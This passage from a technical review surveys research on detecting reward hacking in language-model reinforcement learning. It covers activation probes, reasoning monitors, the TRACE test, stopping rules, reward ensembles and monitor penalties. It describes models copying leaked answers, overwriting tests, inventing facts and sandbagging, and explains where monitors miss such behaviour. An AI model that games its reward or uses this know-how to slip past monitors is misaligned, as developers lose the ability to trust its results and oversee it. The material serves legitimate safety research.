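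A run can go wrong because the policy exploits the reward or because the optimisation itself breaks down. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on experiments with one or a few processors, treats these as separate problems. In one case, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another, a search agent's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, collapsed at step 30.

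If reward rises while evaluation results fall, Verma advises developers to first check the components of the reward and audit the agent's behaviour. If entropy collapses and then explodes, Verma advises them to first check the entropy, the spread of rewards and the length of the outputs.

The number of turns per episode is another easily collected statistic for an agent that searches the web. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, and a turn is typically one search and its result. The count could show that an agent has started to call its tools needlessly, a failure Verma lists for runs that did not reward good search behaviour.

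If turns per episode rise shortly before the training reward falls, developers can use the count as an early warning of a training collapse. The count may not give warning of proxy-gold divergence, in which the training reward keeps rising. A warning of divergence would also be more useful, because a developer without a gold measure may never notice the problem from the reward curve. A collapse soon shows in that curve, so an earlier warning saves only the training steps in between.

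Checking such a signal against held-out accuracy requires a large enough evaluation. Verma describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 samples. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 samples and 2 points with 500. With only 36 samples, a chance dip could easily look like the start of a decline.

### Why estimates of rare exploits can be far too low

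EleutherAI's importance-sampling indicator, described in the previous section, greatly underestimated how often exploits occurred, but its trend could still be used to rank them by how likely they were to become common. An invented example shows how both can be true.

Suppose one in 100 million of a model's responses has a deliberate opening and exploits a test, while 3 in 10,000 have an accidental opening and exploit it. The donor model, which has learned to produce exploits, opens accidentally in only one of every 10,000 responses and deliberately in the rest. There is about a 90% chance that a sample of 1,000 donor responses contains no accidental openings. In that case, the estimated exploit rate is about one in 100 million, although the true rate is 3 in 10,000.

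In most of the remaining cases, exactly one response begins accidentally. The original model is three times as likely as the donor to produce that opening, so the response has a weight of 3 and raises the estimate to 3 in 1,000, ten times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is far too low.

The estimate can still track changes in deliberate exploitation. If deliberate openings became 100 times more likely, the typical estimate would rise a hundredfold, although the total exploit rate would hardly change at first. The trend may therefore help rank exploits, but a developer could not use the estimate to set an alarm at a particular rate, such as one exploit in 1,000 responses. EleutherAI's test used fine-tuning, so it doesn't provide a lead time for reinforcement learning.

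### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a more general kind of warning before a system tips from one state to another. A system in a stable state returns to it after a small disturbance. As that state gradually loses stability, the return takes longer, which is called critical slowing down. The effects of disturbances then accumulate, so fluctuations become larger and successive measurements become more alike.

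A simple model makes this precise. Let x be the system's distance from its stable state, and suppose that after each step:

new x = φx + random noise

Here φ is between 0 and 1, and the state loses stability when φ reaches 1. The correlation between successive values, called the autocorrelation, equals φ. If the noise has variance 1, the variance of x is 1/(1 − φ²).

| φ (autocorrelation) | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x |
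|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

A version of this appears in Ghosh and colleagues' model of GRPO, where training becomes unstable if the algorithm waits too long before updating the copy of the policy that generates responses. The variance of the reward around its final level is inversely proportional to a damping term, which falls to zero as the waiting time approaches a limit. If the limit were 20 steps, the variance would be twice as large at a wait of 10 steps as with almost no wait, and ten times as large at 18. Ghosh and colleagues confirmed the location of the limit in a simple choice problem where the model's main assumption holds exactly, and chose settings for their language-model runs that should keep training well within the stable range.

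But this is again a warning of training collapse, and over-optimisation can happen without any loss of stability. In the constant-growth example, the forces acting on the policy don't change when gold reward peaks, so the theory gives no reason to expect larger or slower fluctuations beforehand.

Abrupt changes can also occur without critical slowing down. A large random disturbance can push a system out of a state that is still stable, and a sudden change in conditions can remove the state before any slowing becomes measurable. In reinforcement learning, a policy may sample a very rare exploit for the first time, and training may then reinforce it quickly. The earlier reward curve may show no warning of this.

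The theory might apply to a shortcut that training initially suppresses. Suppose random variation produces occasional bursts of hacks, and each update multiplies the odds of hacking by 0.8, so a burst halves in about three steps. If honest solutions later earn less reward and the factor rises to 0.95, a burst takes about 14 steps to halve. Once the factor exceeds 1, hacking spreads. The longer bursts before that point would be a real warning, but a developer who could count hacks accurately enough to see them could already monitor the hack rate directly.

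Changes in variance and autocorrelation are also easy to misread. A steadily rising reward curve has an autocorrelation close to 1 even if no tipping point is near, so the trend has to be removed first. Sampling noise also changes with the average reward. If each response scores 0 or 1, the variance of a single score is 0.09 at an average of 0.1 and 0.25 at an average of 0.5. A policy that is only getting better at its task can therefore show almost three times the variance.

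Estimating autocorrelation reliably also takes many steps. To distinguish a value of 0.8 from one of 0.9 by two standard errors, a developer needs about 220 steps at each level. Several of the hacking runs described earlier reached onset before step 170, when the first of these measurements would still have been incomplete.

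## Warnings within a single response, and whether they add to reading the output

The warning times described so far are measured in training steps before hacking becomes common. For several other monitors, warning time is measured in the tokens (words or word fragments) that a model writes before a single response commits to a hack. *HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter coding model wrote a token in about 25 milliseconds, and that a training step took about 107 seconds. At those speeds, a warning 400 tokens ahead comes 10 seconds early, while a warning 40 training steps ahead comes more than an hour early.

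A monitor's lead in training steps cannot be inferred from its lead in tokens alone. Suppose a monitor always detects a hack 400 tokens before the model writes the code for it. If the first hacks appear at step 150, there are none to detect at step 110. The monitor could warn that early only if it also detected something that becomes more common before hacking does, such as responses that consider an exploit and then reject it. The studies in this section did not track such responses during training.

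### Following the signal through a chain of thought

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. They made six versions of each model. They trained the "control" version on ordinary instructions, the "hack" version on examples of gaming an evaluation, and the other four on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data.

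Their monitor relies on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It works as follows:

1. Record the activations in the model's last four layers for each token it writes.
2. Convert them into sparse-autoencoder features, then compress these into fewer numbers.
3. Use a linear classifier for each layer to estimate the probability that the token came from the hack version rather than the control.
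4. Average the probabilities over tokens and layers, and flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

Wilhelm and colleagues trained the monitor only on the control and hack versions, not on the mixtures. They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgements of the finished answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. A perfect score is 1.

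| Hacking data in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If it labelled 80% of a model's answers that way, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

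The classifier's training labels are a bigger problem. Jiang and colleagues point out that the labels record which version of the model produced a response, not whether the response was a hack. Fine-tuning may leave a recognisable trace in everything a model writes, including its honest answers. Such a trace would be present from the first token and could easily be mistaken for an early warning.

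The signal also moved differently in each family. When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability of hacking started high and then declined in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. In Falcon it rose late with 5% or 10% hacking data and was more even with larger shares. These patterns held for chains of thought from 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that read only the first 64 tokens would therefore suit Llama much better than Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the signal as often emerging early, but they don't mark the point at which each response becomes committed to its hack, so we can't give the lead in tokens.

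Wilhelm and colleagues could not measure warning time in training steps either, because they measured the models only after fine-tuning them on hacking data.

### A monitor prepared before the model hacks

Probes are hard to use as early warnings because they usually need labelled examples of the failure, and no such examples exist until the model has failed. Once developers have a reliable way to label failures, they could use that as the monitor instead of a probe. PRIME's activation directions have this weakness because they come from a policy that was already hacking.

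Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, avoid the problem by getting the examples from another model. They built a monitor for GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, before it had learned to hack. The task was to write programs for competition problems, with the same three exploits as in the PRIME experiments. The prompt described the exploits and told the model not to use them. They prepared the monitor in four steps:

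1. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 1,035 imitations of a model's reasoning and answer. In 534 the imagined model uses an exploit, in 247 it considers one but solves the problem honestly, and in 254 it never mentions one.
2. GPT-OSS-20B read these texts, and the researchers recorded its activations in one layer. The model did not have to produce a hack itself.
3. A small network learned to compress the history of activations at each token into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next token's 128 numbers. One of them also had to indicate whether the current passage adopts, develops or implements an exploit.
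4. The researchers froze this network and applied it to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had gone through 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

The texts in which the model rejects an exploit matter because a monitor trained without them might learn only to recognise mentions of cheating.

Manual review confirmed hacks in 5 of 1,995 responses from the original model, while automatic rules flagged 970 responses from the model updated by reinforcement learning. On 553 of the updated model's responses, the frozen monitor had a token-level AUROC of 0.995, meaning that a randomly chosen hacking token scored higher than a randomly chosen non-hacking token 99.5% of the time. The AUROC for whole responses was 0.997.

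Ustaomeroglu and Qu flagged a response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught all 278 hacked responses and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275, a false alarm rate of 5%. Ten of the 14 contained passages about hacking. In one, the model decided to use the always-equal trick but ran out of space before writing any code, so the labelling rules, which apply only to the final answer, did not mark it as hacked.

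That false alarm rate would matter more early in training. If 1% of 10,000 responses were hacks, the rule would catch all 100 but also flag about 500 others, so only one alarm in six would be real. The false alarm rate might be lower at that stage, because a policy that rarely hacks may also produce less reasoning about exploits. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe the alarm rule as exploratory, so it may work better on these responses than on new ones.

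The result answers the objection for failures that developers can anticipate. Unfamiliar exploits remain untested, because Claude's texts covered the same three exploits that the updated model later used. The researchers who wrote Claude's instructions had also read some of the updated model's responses, but they did not give Claude any of them.

The monitor kept working through one training run, which used one random seed and changed the model through a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a compact set of added weights. Other frozen monitors have done worse. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two models to detect four properties, such as whether a prompt contains private information. After fine-tuning with LoRA, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of the tests, compared with about 2% after quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision.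 Privacy probes degraded most. The activations usually still held the information in a shifted form, and in a follow-up test, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired every failed probe without new labels. Duan studied prompts and ordinary fine-tuning, so the percentages may not carry over to reinforcement learning, but they are a reason not to assume that a frozen monitor still works.

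### How many tokens of warning

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also looked at whether the model's internal state changes before it commits to a hack. They used a second network, trained only to predict its own next state, without hacking labels. They sorted its states into 64 clusters and used labelled responses to find the clusters associated with hacking. For each token, they then calculated how much closer the state was to the nearest of these clusters than to the nearest other cluster.

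The paper lined up the 278 hacked responses at the first token marked as hacking and averaged this measure from 400 tokens before it to 249 tokens after. The average began to rise before the marked token. It also did so among the 205 responses with at least 400 tokens before the marked one, so the rise doesn't come from short responses entering the average partway through. The paper gives no single figure for how many tokens ahead the rise began, and it need not have begun at the start of the 400-token window.

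Even this may overstate the warning, because the text before the marked token can already discuss exploits. The labels mark only passages where the model commits to a hack, not those where it only considers one. For example, a model might write "maybe use the exit trick?" 200 tokens before deciding to use it. Its internal state would probably shift at that point, but anyone reading the reasoning would also notice the suggestion.

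The labelling procedure may add a few more tokens, because it drops the first and last 10% of each hacking passage to avoid uncertain boundaries. If the timing analysis uses these trimmed labels, the first marked token of a 200-token passage comes 20 tokens after the passage begins.

A fair test of the internal signal would compare it with a monitor that reads the text up to the same token and predicts whether a hack is coming. Without that comparison, the timing result shows that the internal state changes before the model commits to the hack, but not that it changes before signs of the hack appear in the text.

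### When a simple text match does as well

A small arithmetic experiment shows how little a probe can add when a hack is easy to see. The experimenter used GRPO to train the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B to work out sums such as 25 − 12 − 18. A bug planted in the grader made it accept both the correct answer, −5, and the answer obtained by treating every minus as a plus, 55.

At first the bug had no effect, because the model never produced the wrong answer that the bug rewarded. The experimenter then printed that answer in the prompt as the result of "a previous attempt", added an example of copying it, and lengthened the sums to eight terms. Hacking then took over in about five training steps. The model copied the number in the prompt, and true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

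| Detector | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations over the whole response | AUC 0.998 |
| Linear probe | Activations at the last token of the prompt | AUC 0.565 |
| Size of the answer | The answer | AUC 0.98 |
| String match | The answer and the number in the prompt | 100% correct |

The probe detected the hack almost perfectly, but so did checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt. A probe that read only the first few tokens scored 0.996, but this was not an early warning, because hacked responses were only a few tokens long and those tokens already included the answer. Before the model wrote anything, the probe did little better than guessing.

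The weak result before generation could occur even if the probe missed nothing. If a policy copies the number half the time on every prompt, which responses are hacks is random, and no one could predict them even with perfect knowledge of the policy. A probe might still detect that the policy has a 50% chance of copying, but an AUC calculated over individual responses wouldn't measure this.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking? (2025)* found a more gradual version of the same pattern for harmful answers. Its probes' F1 scores rose steadily from 50 out of 100 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of the reasoning available. Some of what determines a response seems to emerge only as the model writes.

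The arithmetic experimenter also tried to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring at least four lines of working, which the grader didn't check. The model could have written plausible steps and then copied the number, but it solved the sums instead, and accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. It apparently never sampled the disguised hack often enough for training to reinforce it. On this evidence, the hacks learned in training are easy to see in the output, and the disguised hacks that would justify a probe don't develop. But this comes from one very small model on an artificial task, with a single run of each version, and a larger model might well find a disguised hack.

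### What activations add to the finished files

In HackTrace, a much larger comparison, Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems over up to three rounds of writing and testing. The model could edit the visible tests in some problems and only read them in others. The prompts permitted shortcuts because the model rarely took them otherwise (0.9% of attempts in one check).

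They compared a classifier based on 22 simple features of the finished files, such as whether the code contains the expected outputs, with one based on the model's activations while it wrote those files. Each score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem.

| Evidence | Editable tests | Read-only tests | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the finished files | 0.991 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
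| Activations | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.987 |
| Both combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The files alone are slightly better when the model can edit the tests, since a deleted or rewritten test is easy to find. Activations are better when the tests are read-only and the shortcut has to be in the solution. Combining the two reduces wrongly ranked pairs from 15 in 1,000 with the files alone to 3 in 1,000. Activations therefore add information here, but most of what they reveal is also in the files.

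Activations can also give a warning before the model finishes its turn. When the model had written 75% of its final turn, the activation monitor scored 0.949. At 25%, on problems with read-only tests, it scored 0.716. Jiang and colleagues note that these percentages refer to the length of the completed turn and don't measure how long before a shortcut begins the warning comes. At 75%, the shortcut may already be visible in the code. They compared the monitor at these points only with another activation probe, so they didn't test whether it detects a shortcut earlier than a check of the unfinished code would.

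Their most useful finding for early warning may be that monitors work better when trained on all attempted exploits, not only successful ones. If a model tampers with one test but fails another, the attempt is labelled harmless in a dataset of successful exploits. On problems with editable tests, activation monitors trained on successful exploits ranked attempted shortcuts above honest work for only 13% to 65% of pairs. Monitors trained on attempts, successful or not, did so for at least 96%. Failed attempts can come first, as in Wu and Tang's runs, where the policy tampered with its tests long before the tampering succeeded. A monitor trained only on successes could have missed that stage.

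METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a similar division with language models as monitors. It assembled 10,919 records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. Access to the agents' reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, but it was key to detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. METR suspects this is because a reward hack has to appear in the output, such as in the code, whereas a deliberately weak answer may look like an honest failure. METR tested written reasoning, not activations, and most of its sandbagging examples came from models it had told to underperform.

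Internal signals are therefore most useful where there is no easy way to check the output. A fluent answer that a reward model overrates may contain nothing that a program can test, and an expert could take hours to check its claims. Even an easy check requires developers to know what to look for. The string match worked in the arithmetic experiment because the experimenter had planted the bug and so knew what to search for.

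But probes are also hardest to evaluate here. In both the arithmetic experiment and the response-level test of the prepared monitor, a simple check of the output provided the correct labels. A probe scored against those labels can at best equal the check. To show that a probe does better, researchers need labels from a more expensive source, such as careful human review, that catches hacks the check misses.

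### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

Even when the output looks innocent, activations aren't the only alternative. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a different team from CHERRL's, propose a test called TRACE that needs only the model's responses. It relies on the idea that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than solving the problem. A model that is hacking should therefore be able to earn the reward after very little of its reasoning, even if it goes on to write a long and plausible derivation. For each response, the test goes as follows:

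1. Cut off the chain of thought at several points, such as 25%, 50% and 75% of its length.
2. Make the model answer immediately at each point, and record the average proxy reward.
3. Plot reward against the share of reasoning used, and take the area under the curve as the score.
4. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the initial policy.

Suppose an honest model earns average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. The area under the curve of reward against fraction of reasoning is 0.33. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for an area of 0.98.

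Wang and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems that included the answer, disguised as a problem number. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to use the leaked answer while writing normal-looking reasoning. TRACE detected this with an F1 score close to 1, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored under 0.1.

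In another version, the grader accepted any negative number. The model worked through the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of its answer. A reader would notice almost nothing unusual in the reasoning, but when TRACE forced the model to answer early, its answers were already negative.

Checking for a minus sign would also have caught this, as would removing the leaked answer and seeing whether the model failed. Wang and colleagues used checks of this kind to label the hacks. TRACE's advantage is that people can use it without knowing the loophole. When only about a quarter of the problems leaked their answers, Wang and colleagues grouped the responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole.

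TRACE measures hacking that has already begun. During training, its score rose sharply once the model started to hack and stayed flat in a model trained without the loophole. The score could therefore help date the onset of hacking, but it has not been shown to rise at an earlier training step than the hacking itself. Chain-of-thought length and KL divergence changed similarly in both models, so they are poor warnings in this setting.

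The method also assumes that hacking takes little work. If a loophole takes a lot of work to exploit, the score should be lower and the hack harder to detect. However, such hacks may be easier to read in the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues replaced a direct hint with one that had to be calculated, the model had to write out the calculation, and the 72-billion-parameter reader could catch the hack. The method makes the opposite error on problems that need little reasoning, where it flags honest responses because they also earn their reward early. If the initial policy already hacks, the threshold will be too high.

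Finally, TRACE needs a chain of thought to cut short. In one programming environment, the grader accepted any solution containing the word "else", and a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped reasoning, so neither TRACE nor a monitor of its reasoning could work. A probe could still have read the model's activations, but anyone reading the code could also have spotted the exploit by looking for pointless "else" statements.

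## What can be done with the warning time

A developer who gets a warning can stop the run, repair the reward, or change how the policy learns from it. Confirming the warning uses up part of the measured lead.

### How much of a lead is left

Suppose a signal crosses its threshold 40 steps before hacking becomes common. The developer checks it every 20 steps and acts only if the next check confirms the alarm. If the crossing falls exactly on a check, confirmation comes 20 steps later and leaves 20 steps to act. If it falls just after a check, almost 40 steps pass before confirmation and no time is left. In general:

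average time to act = lead − (confirming checks + ½) × check interval

Here that gives 10 steps of warning. PRIME's combined score would have given only four, even though its lead was 40 steps, from step 124 to the hacking at step 164. With checks at steps 120, 140 and 160, the alarm would not be confirmed until step 160. Four steps take about seven minutes at the 107 seconds a step that Jiang and colleagues reported for their coding model.

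Acting without confirmation saves 20 steps but causes more false alarms. Suppose each check of a healthy run has an independent 5% chance of crossing the threshold, and runs last 500 steps. The table shows results for 100 runs, half of which involve reward hacking, for a developer who needs 10 steps to act.

| Steps between checks | Confirming checks | Steps left to act | Healthy runs stopped (of 50) | Hacking runs stopped too late (of 50) |
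|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 to 40 | 36 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 to 20 | 3 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | None | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 2 | 25 to 30 | 1 | 0 |

With checks every 20 steps, dropping the confirming check prevents 25 late stops and causes 33 more needless ones. That is worthwhile if a late stop is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a needless one. Checking every 5 steps reduces both kinds of error but takes four times as many checks. The table also overstates this benefit, because a random fluctuation in the policy may last several steps and trigger several closely spaced checks.

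A late stop does less harm if the developer has saved checkpoints and knows which one to go back to. PRIME's combined score raised the alarm after the gold peak, and it doesn't show where the peak was. It may be better to respond to an alarm by carefully evaluating the last few checkpoints. A false alarm then wastes one evaluation instead of a whole run. Warning time matters more when going back to a checkpoint can't undo the damage, for example if the policy is already serving users.

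### Stopping the run

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a stopping rule needs evidence of quality from outside the proxy. For example, in Zhang and colleagues' simulated computing cluster, a rule that stopped jobs when their training loss levelled off caught only 38% of the declining jobs, because the loss levelled off at about the same time in healthy ones.

About 96 jobs in the simulated workload declined. Stopping a job after a single fall in its evaluation score halted 127 jobs, so at least 30 or so of those were healthy. Waiting for a second successive fall to confirm the decline halted 93, but it raised the share of computing time spent on jobs past their peak from 19% to 27%.

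Many developers instead use a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. Gold reward levelled off sooner with a penalty, but policies at the same KL had the same gold reward whatever the penalty. Penalised policies had higher proxy reward at that KL, so the gap between their proxy and gold reward was larger. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

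If it holds, choosing the strength of a KL penalty amounts to choosing a stopping point in advance, perhaps from the amount of preference data, as Aouad and colleagues advise. Miao and colleagues found that their policy did better when they stopped training at their outlier alarm than when they used a KL penalty. They attribute this to the penalty restricting which policies training can reach. But if the penalty's strength sets the stopping point, the penalty could equally well have done worse because it held the policy at a poorly chosen KL.

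Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule with a guarantee from the geometry described earlier. The developer supplies θ, an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and gold rewards. Training stops as soon as:

gain in proxy reward per unit of distance < sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

While the gain stays above this limit, no reward within an angle θ of the proxy can be falling. If the gain drops below the limit, at least one such reward would fall, and the developer can't rule out that it is the gold reward.

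In the earlier example of a policy that checks its arithmetic and flatters users, the angle is 53° and the proxy's vector has a length of 1.12, so the limit is 0.89. The policy gains 1.12 of proxy reward per unit of distance until it always checks its arithmetic, and 0.5 after that. Because 0.5 is below the limit, the rule stops the policy at the turn, where gold reward peaks.

The rule works less well with the better proxy in that example, which was only 21° from gold. The limit is then 0.36, and after the turn the policy gains only 0.1 per unit of distance. The rule stops training at a gold reward of 0.78, although further training would have raised it to 1.

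This loss is typical. In the simulated environments described earlier, the rule prevented every decline in gold reward, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a decline is essential.

The rule also requires the developer to estimate θ and the occupancy measure, which are both hard to obtain. If θ is set too high, training merely stops too soon, but if it is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and gold reward may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. For a language model, the occupancy measure would have an entry for every possible next token after every possible partial text. The method has only been tested in small environments.

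### Repairing the reward

Repairing the reward lets training continue. One approach is to replace a single reward model with several. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes two cautious ways of combining their scores, which Coste and colleagues tested in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation takes the average and subtracts a multiple of the variance between the models' scores.

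For example, suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 6.0, and another response 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The first response has the higher average, 3.4 against 3.1, but only because one model scores it much higher than the other two do. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so it ranks the second response higher, at 3.0 against 2.0. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), combining scores cautiously can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the preference labels are noisy.

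*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single reward models, and that they generalised best when their members differed in pretraining, not only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members made some of the same mistakes.

Shared errors limit the benefit of averaging reward models, as the earlier noise formula shows. With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 1/3, 75% of a response's apparent advantage was real. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all the reward models. Averaging four of them raises the real share to 83%, but averaging any number can't raise it above 86%. Shared errors also make disagreement between the models a poor warning sign, since the models agree on the responses they all overrate.

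### Hacking can return after a repair

When the proxy is a set of tests, a developer can repair it by closing the loopholes. Beigi and colleagues tested this on the copies of their policy made near step 180.

Closing two of the three known exploits mostly shifted the hacking to the third. After 60 more steps, the policy used the remaining exploit in 49% to 61% of its outputs, depending on which exploit was left open. The policy's score for reasoning about that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. A developer checking every 20 steps could easily miss such a short lead.

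Switching to gold reward seemed to suppress hacking much better. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, and honest solutions recovered, but the combined PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When Beigi and colleagues restored the original proxy after 80 steps of gold reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to appear from the start of training. A low hack rate after a repair is therefore weak evidence that the policy has lost the ability to hack.

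But comparing 22 steps with 164 exaggerates the difference. The original policy hardly hacked for most of its 164 steps, whereas the repaired one still hacked 3% of the time. If the original run ended near step 200, its hack rate started to climb around step 140, about 24 steps before sustained hacking began. The rebound may therefore have been no faster than the original rise. Growth from the remaining 3% could explain it without any special role for the abilities that PRIME measures. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train on gold reward until hacks were as rare as at the start, then restore the proxy.

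The developer has less time to catch hacking after a repair. If checks run every 20 steps and an alarm needs one confirming check, hacking could return before the alarm is confirmed. It would make sense to check more often, and to keep doing so if later training might contain a similar loophole.

### Using the signal in training

A developer can also feed the warning signal into training, so that responses that look like hacks earn less. Wu and Tang did this with the shortcut direction described earlier, in a method they call Advantage Modification:

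1. Project each response's activations onto the shortcut direction.
2. Subtract the average score for the group of responses to the same prompt, and divide by the standard deviation, to get z.
3. If z is positive, multiply the response's reward by 1 − α × σ(z), where σ is the function used earlier to turn score differences into probabilities.
4. Compute the GRPO advantages from the adjusted rewards.

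Wu and Tang write that they read the activations at the last token of the prompt. That would give every response in a group the same score, so they presumably mean the last token of the response.

The paper describes the adjustment as a discount, but with α = 2, the value it uses, the adjustment is a penalty. Whenever z is positive, σ(z) is above 0.5, which makes the reward for a successful hack negative. A hack that normally earns 3.5 would earn −1.6 if its z were 1. With α = 1 it would still earn 0.9, more than the 0.5 that an honest program gets for compiling but failing the tests. This probably explains why Phi-4-mini's hack rate was still 84% with α = 1.

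| Model and training | Hack rate | LeetCode problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, loophole | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, loophole and Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-4-mini, no loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, loophole | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, loophole and Advantage Modification | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no loophole | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The method recovered most of the lost coding ability and hardly affected coding scores when there was no loophole. But a quarter of Phi-4-mini's outputs were still hacks. One weakness is that z compares responses only within a group, so if every response in a group is a hack, roughly half score below the group's average and keep their full reward. The method should therefore work best while hacks are rare, which is a reason to turn it on early.

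Ustaomeroglu and Qu had prepared their monitor before their model learned to hack, and they first used it for steering, which changes the model's activations as it writes but not its weights. Whenever the monitor's score for the current token went above 0.5, they shifted the activations in the direction that lowered the score.

On 64 programming problems, steering cut detected hacking from 37.5% to zero. The model solved 14 problems honestly, up from 12, but more of its responses ended without an answer. The model had hacked on half of these problems before, so 37.5% is not a typical hack rate. With only 64 responses, the true rate under steering could still be almost 5%. At a stronger steering setting, one program still cheated in a different way, by ignoring its input and returning memorised answers in the order of the tests.

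In a second experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the reinforcement learning from the beginning with the monitor's scores included in the reward. Tokens that the monitor flagged lost 4 points, and a response that met the alarm rule described earlier also lost its 4-point reward for passing the tests. With all three random seeds, hacking stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice the length of the original run. These policies also solved more new problems honestly than policies trained without the monitor.

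A much simpler linear probe did about as well, so the benefit doesn't depend on the more elaborate monitor. But neither monitor was tested on an unfamiliar exploit, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose one of the thresholds after looking at outputs from the hacking model. With all of these methods, a signal may stop being informative once training optimises against it.

### How well interventions work across tasks

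*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, reports less encouraging results for simple penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where it could overwrite the test function, with ten seeds per setting. When a probe or a language-model judge flagged a response as a hack, they penalised it, but most runs still ended in hacking.

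They also simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping a random share of them. These did at least as well as the real monitors, even when they were less accurate. Programs earn the same rewards as in Wu and Tang's runs, and a penalty of 3 cancels the reward for passing the tests. Against a simulated monitor that is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25 if the policy solves 35% of the problems, which was roughly its success rate when hacking usually began.

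By the same arithmetic, the two options earn equal reward when the policy solves 20% of problems. Below that rate, hacking earns more even against this fairly accurate monitor. Against a monitor that is right 70% of the time, hacking earns more until the policy solves 60% of problems.

This helps explain why easier training problems reduced hacking. Without a monitor, all ten runs on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on average with the easiest set. That delay is longer than PRIME's 40-step lead, although the models and tasks differ. Developers can get this delay by changing the training data before the run starts, much as they could use Deng and colleagues' simulator to choose a training recipe that delays hacking.

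Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and, where the monitor was a judge, a more capable model. They tested this on two other tasks:

- **Medical questions.** The policy could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The improved judge lowered the rate of such answers by 23 percentage points, to the level of a policy trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance.
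- **Short biographies.** The policy could raise its score by inventing facts. The simple judge had no effect, while the improved one lowered hacking by 86 points. An improved probe lowered it by only 9, because it caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training.
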